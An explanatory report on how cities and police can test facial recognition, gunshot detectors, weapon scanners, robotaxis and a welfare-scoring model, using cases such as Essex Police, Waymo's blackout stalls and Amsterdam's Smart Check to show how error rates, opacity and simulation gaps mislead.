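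Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments after receiving that study. The last deployment before the pause was on 26 August 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. Some reports mistakenly date the pause to March 2026, which is when the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, made it public.

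The NPL's results came three months after Cambridge's. They showed a difference in the same direction, with detection rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but it was not statistically significant. More Black volunteers took part on the day with the highest detection rate, so conditions that day may explain some of the gap.

Essex's data ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to ask both teams together why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). This was good advice, because the gap between 89% and 50.7% suggests that something about the cameras, photographs, street or scoring greatly affects the results, and Essex can't fix it without knowing what it is.

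Essex Police resumed live facial recognition in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. Its *Live Facial Recognition: Algorithm Performance, Testing and Threshold Setting*, published in May, explains that the police chief scientific adviser had considered lowering the threshold to 51. He thought this was not necessarily worthwhile, because it would have raised detection by 1.7 percentage points but also false alerts by 0.23 points.

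The 0.23-point increase appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000. With Essex's lists of about 2,300 photographs, the increase would be roughly one extra false alert per 34,000 passers-by. His conclusion still seems reasonable. If 20,000 people pass during a deployment and 15 of them are on the watchlist, a threshold of 51 would add, on average, about 0.6 false alerts and only about 0.3 correct ones.

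The same document claims that neither study found evidence that the software "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". That is hard to reconcile with Wilding and Booth's account of the Cambridge report, in which four of the six people misidentified in the trial were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. The researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. Six cases are too few to measure the size of a disparity, but they are a reason to run a larger trial.

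### Ten false alerts among three million faces

Police also publish results from ordinary deployments. Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged, spoke to the others for less than five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert. The later Croydon pilot produced one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

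Ten false alerts in three million faces is about one in 300,000. At the laboratory's rate of one in 6,000, the Met would have had about 500. A higher threshold could explain much of the gap, since the laboratory recorded no false alerts at 0.64. But detection fell to 79% at that threshold, and the Met's results can't show whether its detection rate fell similarly. If 1,000 wanted people triggered alerts, the cameras could have missed another 100 or another 1,000 without changing the published figures.

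As a partial check, the Met's operators put an officer working nearby on a "blue list" and regularly confirm that the system recognises that officer, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. This should expose a camera that has failed or points the wrong way. It can't measure how often the system would detect thousands of people with worse photographs, so forces would also need to repeat the volunteer trials.

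Eight of the Met's ten false alerts were for Black people. The force said that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant. Checking the claim about significance requires an estimate of the crowd's racial make-up at each deployment. If everyone were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, eight or more of the ten false alerts would be for Black people about 5% of the time if half of the passers-by were Black, but only about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were.

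Even a significant imbalance would not show what caused it. The algorithm might confuse Black faces more often, or the watchlist might contain more Black people, giving Black passers-by more chances to resemble someone on it. The seeded trials can separate these explanations because the laboratory used equal numbers of photographs from each group. Doing so is harder in live use because Essex Police doesn't routinely record the demographic make-up of its watchlists.

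### What counts as an error

An error rate also depends on its denominator. In the Western Australian trial, eight of the 209 alerts were incorrect, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The force published this as 0.0009% of the faces scanned, a figure that might matter to a person in the crowd. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know the share of alerts that were incorrect, which was 3.8%.

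Arguments about the Met's early trials were partly about this choice. Tony Thompson's *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019) reports that independent researchers found only eight correct matches out of 42, while the force attacked their findings. Mansfield gives a false alert rate of about one in 1,000 passers-by for the software of that period. Both figures can easily be true of the same system when few passers-by are wanted.

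The number of faces scanned can be uncertain, which makes the false alert rate uncertain too. Jennings reports that Essex had four false alerts among 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments, or about one in 650,000. Essex Police gives the same four alerts and 76 deployments on its web page but only "more than 108,000 faces", or about one false alert in 27,000. The larger total seems more plausible because individual deployments on that page often exceed 20,000 faces. A buyer should ask how the software counts a person who passes twice or whose face it loses and finds again.

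The force traced all four false alerts to poor photographs that staff had loaded into the system. The supplier has since changed the software to reject such images. A rehearsal with a real watchlist might have exposed this weakness, which a test of the algorithm on clean custody photographs would have missed.

Police also have to decide when an alert is correct. Essex Police calls an alert "true" if the two pictures show the same person, and "confirmed true" if officers have established this by speaking to the person. Across the 16 deployments on its web page, the force counted 145 positive alerts and 118 positive interventions. Some of the other 27 people may have left before officers reached them, in which case an operator's visual comparison may be the only evidence that the alerts were correct.

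Arrest counts are a poor measure of how well a system recognises faces. A correct match may lead to no arrest because the person was on the watchlist for a court restriction and was obeying it. An officer may also arrest someone after a false match because of something found during the stop. Arrest counts do measure what police did with the system, which is worth knowing.

### Searching stored photographs

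The NPL has also tested software from Idemia that the Home Office plans to use in a national matching service, for searches with photographs from an investigation and pictures that an officer takes on a phone. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) states that the software can run at settings with high accuracy and no significant demographic variation. Those results do not cover live crowds, where people are moving and the system has only seconds to respond.

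Searches using stored images can also return a list of innocent people who look like the suspect when the suspect isn't in the database. In the 2022 tests, NEC's software ranked the right person first in all of about 4,000 searches, but that person was always in the database. The searches had no minimum similarity score, so they returned the closest matches regardless. Evaluators should include searches for people who aren't in the database and check whether the trained staff reject every candidate.

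In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, and held him for nearly ten hours after a facial recognition search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. A human check has limited value when the software has already selected the innocent person who looks most like the suspect, so evaluators also need to measure officers' error rate on these lookalikes.

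### Gunshot detectors

A gunshot detector locates a bang by comparing when the sound reaches several microphones. Software, sometimes with human reviewers, classifies the sound as a gunshot or not. Tall buildings can block the direct sound or create echoes, so test results from an open field may not apply downtown.

The ground truth for gunshot alerts is usually what police find at the scene, which leaves many alerts unresolved. In a hypothetical example, a city receives 100 alerts in a month. Police find cartridge cases, damage or a victim at 15 locations and a different cause, such as fireworks, at 25. They find nothing at the other 60.

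| How the evaluator treats the 60 unresolved alerts | Share of alerts judged right |
|---|---|
| As false alerts | 15% |
| As real shots unless someone proves otherwise | 75% |
| Leaves them out | 38% |

An auditor could report the first figure and a supplier the second, and both would match the record. Leaving out the unresolved alerts also skews the results, because a shot that hits someone is easier to confirm than one fired into the air. Officers may find no cartridge case after a real shot, since some guns don't eject them and officers may search the wrong yard. But counting every unexplained bang as a shot treats alerts that may have been fireworks as correct detections.

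Gunshots that the detector misses are harder to count. Evaluators can compare its alerts with hospital records and emergency calls, but these leave out shots that nobody reported, which cities often buy detectors to learn about.

For gunshot detectors, the nearest equivalent to placing volunteers in a crowd is controlled firing. Police fire into a bullet trap at recorded times and places, including courtyards and streets beside tall buildings, and set off fireworks at other times and places. The evaluators should not tell the people reviewing alerts when the test will happen. The evaluators also need a pass mark for location accuracy, since an alert on the wrong block may send officers away from a victim.

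The share of a gunshot detector's alerts that are correct depends on the number of other bangs as well as the number of shots. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of shots and wrongly flags 1% of other bangs. On an ordinary night with two shots and 50 other bangs, about 78% of its alerts will be right. On a holiday with two shots and 5,000 fireworks, the share falls to about 3%. Police dispatchers would have good reason to trust its alerts less that night, even though the detector is no worse at telling shots from fireworks.

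A gunshot detector can be right every time without making the city safer, because the shooter may have left before officers arrive. To test whether it improves safety, a city would need to compare response times, victims' survival or solved cases in districts with the detector against those in similar districts without it. If prosecutors use an alert as evidence, the supplier's secrecy about its algorithm may also become an issue in court.

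### Weapon scanners at a station entrance

Staff at a weapon scanner can check most alerts by searching the person. They don't normally search anyone who passes without an alert, so an ordinary trial can measure false alerts but not missed weapons.

Suppose 10,000 people enter a subway station, two of them are carrying illegal guns, and the scanner detects 90% of guns but wrongly flags 4% of everyone else. On average, staff would search about 400 people without guns and 1.8 people with them. At one minute each, these searches would take nearly seven hours of staff time. A false alert rate of 4% may be tolerable at a courthouse with few visitors but cause queues at a busy station, where the queues can become a safety problem.

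Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a weapon. Suppose that 100 alerts include three illegal knives, seven legal work tools and five guns carried by off-duty police officers, while the rest are laptops and umbrellas. Then 3% of the alerts were correct if the scanner is meant to find illegal weapons, and 15% if it is meant to find any blade or gun. The operator should choose the definition before the trial, because afterwards it will be tempting to choose the one that gives the better result.

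A pilot that finds no guns is especially hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody brought one, people carrying guns saw the scanner and used another entrance, or the scanner missed the guns. Testers could estimate how likely a miss is by carrying disabled guns in ordinary bags among rush-hour passengers.

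## Judging a system whose workings are hidden

Testers can measure a system's errors without knowing how it works, for example by placing volunteers in a crowd or disabled guns in bags. But after a bad result, someone has to find the cause, and the city may have to convince residents that the repair worked. Both may be impossible if the system's workings are hidden.

### Three kinds of opacity

A model can be too complex for even its developer to understand. Engineers can print out every parameter of a vision model and still be unable to say why it missed a woman pushing a pram. Anyone with access to such a model can still test it.

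A supplier can also keep its data and code secret, which prevents independent testing because outsiders can't choose the tests or check whether the test images were also in the training set. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed software sold to military commanders and acknowledged that they had no exact information about how each product worked. They warned that the officers deciding whether to use such software may also lack this information.

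Lastly, an operator can withhold its incident records. Even if its system is simple and well tested, the public then can't find out how often the system fails or whom it affects, so outsiders can't hold the operator to account.

Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. Publishing the code of a large neural network doesn't make the network understandable, and a tool that explains individual decisions doesn't help a city count the cars that blocked its streets.

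### The stalled cars that Waymo would not count

During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets, mainly because they sent more requests for remote assistance than the staff could handle. On 9 January 2026, officials at the California Public Utilities Commission asked how many had stalled and when. Waymo's representative said that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but he withheld the total and the timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. A judge asked in writing for the number of stoppages and how long they lasted, in questions reproduced in a response that Waymo (2026) later filed.

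By a city hearing on 2 March, it was public that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had been inoperable for two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo still declined to tell the hearing how long the cars had obstructed traffic, according to the county's transport authority, SFCTA. The duration matters as much as the count, because if 1,500 cars each blocked a lane for three minutes, the total would be 75 hours of blocked lanes, and if each blocked one for an hour, it would be 1,500 hours.

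Waymo did volunteer that its cars had crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident. The 7,000 crossings can't be compared directly with the 1,500 cars, because one car may have stalled several times. To calculate a failure rate, the city would need to know how many dark intersections the cars approached and how many of those approaches ended in a stall.

SFCTA also says Waymo wouldn't disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide. The number on duty that evening would be more useful.

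Some of this secrecy is defensible, because a competitor could learn something about Waymo's costs from a staffing ratio. A competitor would probably gain less from the number of stalled cars, which were standing on public streets where anyone could have counted them.

A city can't rely on the courts to settle such disputes quickly or in its favour. In February 2022 a Sacramento judge upheld Waymo's redactions in state records, apparently in part because the requester never joined the case, according to the Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022). That June, another court ruled that the utilities commission must obey the state's public records law but let it withhold the letters in dispute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court says California utilities commission must obey state Public Records Act* (2022).

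### What an evaluator can do with each kind of access

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send chosen inputs and count the errors | The cause of an error; backdoors with unknown triggers |
| Logs from service | Reconstruct incidents; count alerts, stoppages and staff overrides | Events the system missed or the operator chose not to log |
| Training data | Look for missing groups, wrong labels and copies of test images | What the model learned from the data; later changes to the model |
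| Model internals and code | Run unlimited private tests; scan for backdoors; read hand-written rules | How staff use the output; performance on people and streets absent from the tests |

Testers can find weaknesses in a system just by querying it. Suppose they take 1,000 pictures of a pedestrian at a crossing and edit a copy of each to put the person in a wheelchair. If the detector finds the pedestrian in 980 of the originals but only 900 of the edited copies, it probably has a weakness. But the testers can't tell whether the training set had too few wheelchairs, whether someone poisoned the labels, or whether the editing made the pictures look odd. If they had the training data, they could count the wheelchairs in it and check how they were labeled.

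If the queries go to the supplier's computers, the testers also have to trust that the model they are testing is the one on sale. The supplier could update the model the next day without telling them.

Logs help to identify the cause when different failures look alike from the street. Waymo could state in its recall filing for the San Antonio flood that the car had detected the water and slowed down. A car that had never detected the water might have looked much the same to a bystander.

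The operator usually decides what goes into the logs. Lin and colleagues point out that apparent differences in performance can partly reflect how companies define and record events. The blackout count, for example, includes only cars stopped for two minutes or more, so it would leave out a car that stood in a junction for 110 seconds. Another company might count every stop over 30 seconds and look far worse.

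The operator also tends to have the best data and an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks. The study depended on mileage figures that public crash databases lack, so outsiders could not have done it alone. Lin and colleagues want operators to publish their definitions and assumptions and, where feasible, let others repeat the analysis, though they don't consider such studies invalid.

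Evaluators who want to test for discrimination often lack data on ethnicity, because many organisations don't record it. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a tool that looks for unequal treatment without demographic labels, by searching for groups of similar cases with unusual outcomes. Someone still has to find out who is in those groups and whether there is a legitimate reason for the difference.

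### Amsterdam's openly documented welfare model

Amsterdam's experiment with Smart Check, an algorithm that scored welfare applications, is a good test of how much openness helps. The system did not analyze street scenes, but few cities have let outsiders examine an AI system so closely.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications to send to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. Smart Check's developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them such as postal codes.

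They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input. In its basic form, the risk score p is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where b is a constant, x₁ to x₁₅ are the 15 facts about the applicant, and each f is a curve that anyone can plot. A score above 0.56 sent the application for investigation. As an invented example, suppose that earlier benefits contribute +0.5, assets −0.4 and the number of past addresses +0.3, and everything else cancels out. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60, so the model flags the application. Without the contribution from addresses, the score would be 0.52 and the application would go through. The applicant could see that the addresses had made the difference and check whether the city had counted them correctly.

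The curve for addresses would not show whether migrants tend to have more addresses than other applicants. To detect that kind of bias, the city had to compare outcomes for different groups. It ran the model on recent applications and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

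| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that each group would bear the same burden of mistaken investigations.

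That choice involves a trade-off. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data warranted investigation. If the city had brought the second measure down to 13.7% for both groups, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. As long as the underlying rates differ, no adjustment can make a useful but imperfect model equal on every measure.

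The developers then reweighted the training data. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to cases that warranted investigation and more weight to cases that did not. This removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The reweighting also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

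The 2023 pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications, contradicted the internal tests. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at choosing whom to investigate. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. In November 2023 the city stopped the pilot, after spending an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a consultant.

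Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed, although reporters and city staff could inspect every part of the model. Lighthouse Reports does have a convincing explanation for the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applications, so the threshold was probably too low. Anyone with access to the training data could have predicted this distribution shift.

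Some of the gap between women and men may have been due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The sample was also far too small to check combinations of characteristics, such as migrant women with children. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, with an average of only 50 applicants each.

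Amsterdam's openness let outsiders check its account. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city immediately handed over everything the reporters had requested. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse had spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code for a similar system, according to *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. But Amsterdam's model files were not enough for an audit, because the reporters also needed the results for real applicants, which data protection law barred the city from sharing. So the reporters wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned only totals for each group.

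This arrangement protects privacy, but the auditors have to trust the totals. The reporters found no sign that anyone had altered the totals. They did find that the city could no longer reproduce its own split between training and test data, and that some figures for the reweighted model didn't match the published bias report.

The city's public account is also incomplete. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city marks the system as out of use but still claims that the model can choose applications for investigation better than a member of staff, without mentioning that the pilot found otherwise.

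### Saliency maps and other explanations

Most vision models have nothing like Smart Check's 15 curves, so developers use separate methods to explain their output. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected the answer. Developers can make one by calculating how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for "pedestrian". They can also cover small patches of the image in turn and record how far the score falls.

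Other methods divide a score among the inputs to show how much each contributed, or look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, such as "two addresses instead of four". A language model can also write an explanation in plain English, but it may sound convincing even if it doesn't describe the real cause.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Testers can check this in several ways:

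- They can blank out the highlighted pixels. If removing the top 10% cuts the pedestrian score from 0.95 to 0.30, while removing a random 10% cuts it only to 0.90, the map has probably found something important. This test is imperfect because an image full of holes is itself unlike the training data.
- They can replace the model's parameters with random numbers and make a new map. The map should change completely, since the model no longer knows anything. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods produced almost the same picture anyway. Those methods were mostly tracing edges in the image.
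- They can train a model to rely on a known shortcut, such as a small mark in the corner of every picture of a bus, and check whether the map highlights the mark.

Even a faithful saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. If a detector reads a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, the map may highlight the sign, as it would for a correct reading. In San Antonio, a map highlighting the floodwater would have confirmed that the car had detected it, but would not have explained why the car kept driving.

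Faithful explanations may not help people catch errors either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports experiments in which about 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. Pricing apartments differs greatly from checking face matches, so a city should run its own experiment with the staff who will use the system.

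Such an experiment has to count the two kinds of error separately. Suppose that officers review 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

| | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 810 | 60 | 870 |
| With explanations | 873 | 30 | 903 |

In this invented example, the explanations raise officers' overall accuracy from 87% to 90.3%, but they also raise the number of wrong alerts that officers accept from 40 to 70. A supplier could truthfully advertise the higher accuracy even though officers were stopping more innocent people. The trial therefore needs plenty of alerts that the evaluators know to be wrong, and the evaluators should randomly assign officers to see explanations or not.

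### Interpretable models or better tests

Some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin, think cities should avoid the problem by using models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation of an opaque model can't match the model perfectly, because otherwise the explanation could replace it. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which. She also disputes the assumption that understandable models are less accurate, particularly for structured data such as application forms.

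Defenders of performance testing reply that people need to know how often a system fails and whom it harms, and that only such tests can show this. Amsterdam's experience supports their view. Its model was understandable, but the pilot still found problems that people had missed when reading the model's curves. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* also describes the system used in checks on Dutch students as a simple rule-based algorithm, yet the system contributed to indirect discrimination in those checks between 2012 and 2023.

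Performance tests don't give individuals a way to challenge a decision. An applicant who learns that the city counted an old address twice can have the record corrected, but an average error rate wouldn't help her do that. An understandable model can also be easier to repair, because engineers can change one curve and predict the effect.

For welfare scores, inspection priorities and other decisions based on a few dozen facts, a city should choose an interpretable model unless an opaque one performs much better in a fair trial. Interpretable models are usually not an option for camera images, because nobody can follow what happens to millions of pixels. The city then has to rely mainly on tests and logs, and should treat saliency maps as clues for engineers rather than as evidence of safety.

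Amsterdam found its original model's bias in a trial that had no consequences for applicants. The city's mistake was to treat the repaired model's good results as more reliable than they were. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. That is true of its full extent, but the Amsterdam trial shows that some bias can be found earlier.

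A city should also test the process that the system would replace. Amsterdam did, and found its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When it dropped Smart Check, it went back to relying on those caseworkers' judgment. Jiahao Chen, an AI consultant interviewed by the Pulitzer Center, asked why AI systems are held to a higher standard than people. One reason is that a single model applies the same error to every applicant. Even so, the city knew about a bias in its existing process and had repeatedly postponed a promised report on it.

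### What to require before purchase

A city has the most bargaining power before it signs. It should ask for at least the following:

- The supplier identifies the exact version it is selling, gives notice of every update, and lets the city repeat its tests before the update goes live.
- The city or its chosen evaluator can run as many tests as it likes on its own computers and publish the results. If the supplier won't release the model, it runs the evaluator's tests under supervision and keeps the inputs and outputs.
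- The supplier documents where the training data came from, which places and groups it covers, and how people labelled it. It keeps the training and test splits so that others can repeat the original results.
- The system logs the time, place, software version, input or a secure reference to it, output, threshold and staff response for each alert or stoppage. The city owns these records and can read them without the supplier's software.
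- The operator reports incidents by a fixed deadline, with agreed definitions. For stalled vehicles, the report covers the number of stops, the length of each, the location, any emergency vehicle affected and the number of remote staff on duty.
- The contract lists which items are confidential and for how long. Counts of events on public streets are never on the list.
- The city can end the contract without penalty if the system misses its pass marks in a pilot.

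Settling confidentiality in advance should save time later. A filing published by SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, made a similar argument about applications for driverless taxi services, supporting a state resolution that would decide specific trade-secret claims once so that officials didn't have to argue them again for each request. The filing was answering an industry group's argument that a young industry needs more secrecy. That may justify protecting designs and costs, but cities most need to see incident records when an industry is young.

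Some of these terms can't go in a purchase contract, because a city doesn't buy a robotaxi service. In California, state agencies hold most of the power to regulate Waymo, so San Francisco would need the state to put the reporting terms into the company's permit.

The EU AI Act will require some of these records. As passed in 2024, it requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and welfare, to prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging and tell users how accurate the system is and when it may fail. Organisations using such a system must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Lighthouse Reports notes that high-risk systems must also be registered with the European Commission.

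A city buying a system now can't rely on those duties yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes military systems and leaves most requirements for road vehicles to separate vehicle law. Six months of logs may also be too little, since a bias that affects a small group can take a year to detect. A city can require a longer period in its contract, provided it strictly limits who may see the personal data.

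## Simulation, test tracks and supervised street trials

A contract can give a city the right to test a driverless car, but the tests must also be safe. Developers usually test the software with recordings and simulation first, then on a closed track, and only later on public streets. Trials generally become slower and more expensive at each stage, so finding faults early saves time and money.

### Replaying recorded drives

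Engineers can feed camera, radar and lidar data from earlier drives into new software and record what it would have done. This requires little beyond computing time. A thousand computers could replay 10,000 hours of driving at its original speed in ten hours, so a developer can rerun every known failure after each change to the software.

Engineers could replay a recording of the San Antonio flood to test whether a new software version outputs a brake command when the water comes into view, but not whether the car would stop in time, because the recorded images keep moving closer to the water regardless of the software's output.

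Some replay tools rebuild the scene so that the car can move freely while other road users repeat their recorded paths. If the car brakes earlier than the original did, the vehicle behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, cites evidence that tests on fixed inputs can disagree with tests in which the car's actions change what it encounters. Failing in replay is a good reason to reject a version of the software, but passing is weak evidence that it should be approved.

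### Simulation in which other road users react

In closed-loop simulation, other road users respond to the car. Simulated drivers brake, yield or push in according to a traffic model. Testers might describe a van pulling out of a side street, then vary its speed, its distance from the car and the weather over thousands of runs.

*TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated runs with Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program. The runs took 936 hours on several rented servers with 36 processor cores each. Autoware crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate that the researchers used for comparison.

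That figure depends on the simulated drivers as well as on Autoware. If those drivers cut in more aggressively than real ones, the figure is too high. On the other hand, it may be too low because the researchers gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects, so the software could not crash by failing to detect one.

A car can also pass simulated tests because the simulator omits the same hazards as its driving software. Suppose a team assumes that children step into the road only from the pavement. Its software doesn't slow down beside a queue of stopped cars, and its simulator never sends a child out from between them, so the car could complete a million runs without a collision. This can happen without an explicit assumption if engineers build both the driving software and the simulated traffic from the same recordings, and those recordings lack a rare behaviour. Running more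 of these simulations won't expose the omission. The team needs scenarios from other sources, such as crash reports, fire crews and people who didn't work on the car.

### Checking a simulator against reality

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead testers. It can miss failures that happen in reality, which creates false confidence, or produce failures that don't happen in reality, which creates false alarms.

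Testers check a simulator's accuracy by running the same scenarios in the simulator and with a real car. They can begin with the parts, for example by sending identical steering and braking commands to the simulated and real cars and comparing their paths, and then compare complete runs. They should write down the simulator's predictions before the real runs and use scenarios that nobody used to tune it.

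In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) tested two driving programs, one using a camera and the other mainly lidar, on indoor tracks with obstacles. They used a small model car and a digital copy of it. Besides pure simulation, they tried feeding simulated sensor data to the physical model car, and a "mixed reality" version in which they added virtual objects to real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the track.

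| Program and track | Real car | Pure simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, harder layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, harder layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

A camera program failed in the simulator but worked on the real track. In one room, the same program succeeded in the simulator, but the real car failed every time. On an easier layout, both programs completed every run in every set-up, so testing that layout alone would have shown perfect agreement between the simulator and the real car.

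When the researchers gave the lidar program the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so its earlier failures had come from errors in perception. A simulator that supplies perfect perception, as TeraSim did in the Autoware test, would have hidden those errors.

The simulated car also turned left in a circle with a radius about 45% smaller than the real car's. Its right turns were much closer to the real car's, so someone who checked only right turns would have missed most of the error.

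The failure rates come from small samples with an indoor model car, so they don't apply to a taxi. Mixed reality did best, but it needs a real car and a safe place to drive it, which removes much of simulation's cost advantage.

There is little evidence about which simulator errors matter. In the review of 235 studies, 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation, but only 61 studies used more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy and driving behaviour. Even those didn't establish which errors change a pass into a fail. A buyer should therefore ask how many real failures the supplier's simulator missed and how many of its predicted failures did not occur on a track, even if its graphics are realistic.

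### A closed track and the collision in Santa Monica

On a closed track, a real car faces staged hazards, such as soft dummies on motorised platforms. If engineers need ten minutes to reset the track between runs, they can complete about 48 runs in an eight-hour day. The tests use real brakes, tyres and sensors, but cover only the layouts and behaviour that somebody thought to stage.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, is an example of what a test track can reproduce. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US crash investigator. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was travelling north at 17 mph near an elementary school while five vehicles queued in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth vehicle, moved towards its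 front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and did not need medical transport.

The weather was clear and the road was dry. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause in its account of 3 March.

Waymo said that its car immediately detected the girl and braked to under 6 mph before hitting her, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026). The company also defended the car by citing a peer-reviewed model of how a fully attentive human driver would have responded. The model can help judge the car's reaction once the child was visible, but not whether 17 mph was a sensible speed beforehand.

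US regulators are examining how fast and how cautiously a Waymo self-driving car was travelling before it struck a child near an elementary school. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Its investigation will consider whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school and the young pedestrians, according to The Pulse of NH's *Federal officials investigate after Waymo self-driving vehicle strikes child near elementary school* (2026).

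According to the stopping-distance formula that Vassilev and colleagues used for stop signs, a car with a one-second reaction time on dry asphalt needs about 12 metres to stop from 17 mph, but only about 6 metres from 10 mph. If a child appeared 8 metres ahead, only the slower car would stop in time. An automated car may react in less than a second, but at 17 mph it still travels 3.8 metres in half a second.

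Testers could rebuild the scene with a line of parked vehicles and a child-sized dummy hidden behind a tall one. They would vary the car's speed, the dummy's speed and the distance at which the dummy appears, and record whether the car hits it and at what speed. They would also need some runs where no dummy crosses but there are a crossing guard, double-parked cars and other dummies on the pavement. A cautious car should slow down on these runs too. A test that scored only how the car brakes for a crossing dummy would fail to detect a car that always approaches too fast.

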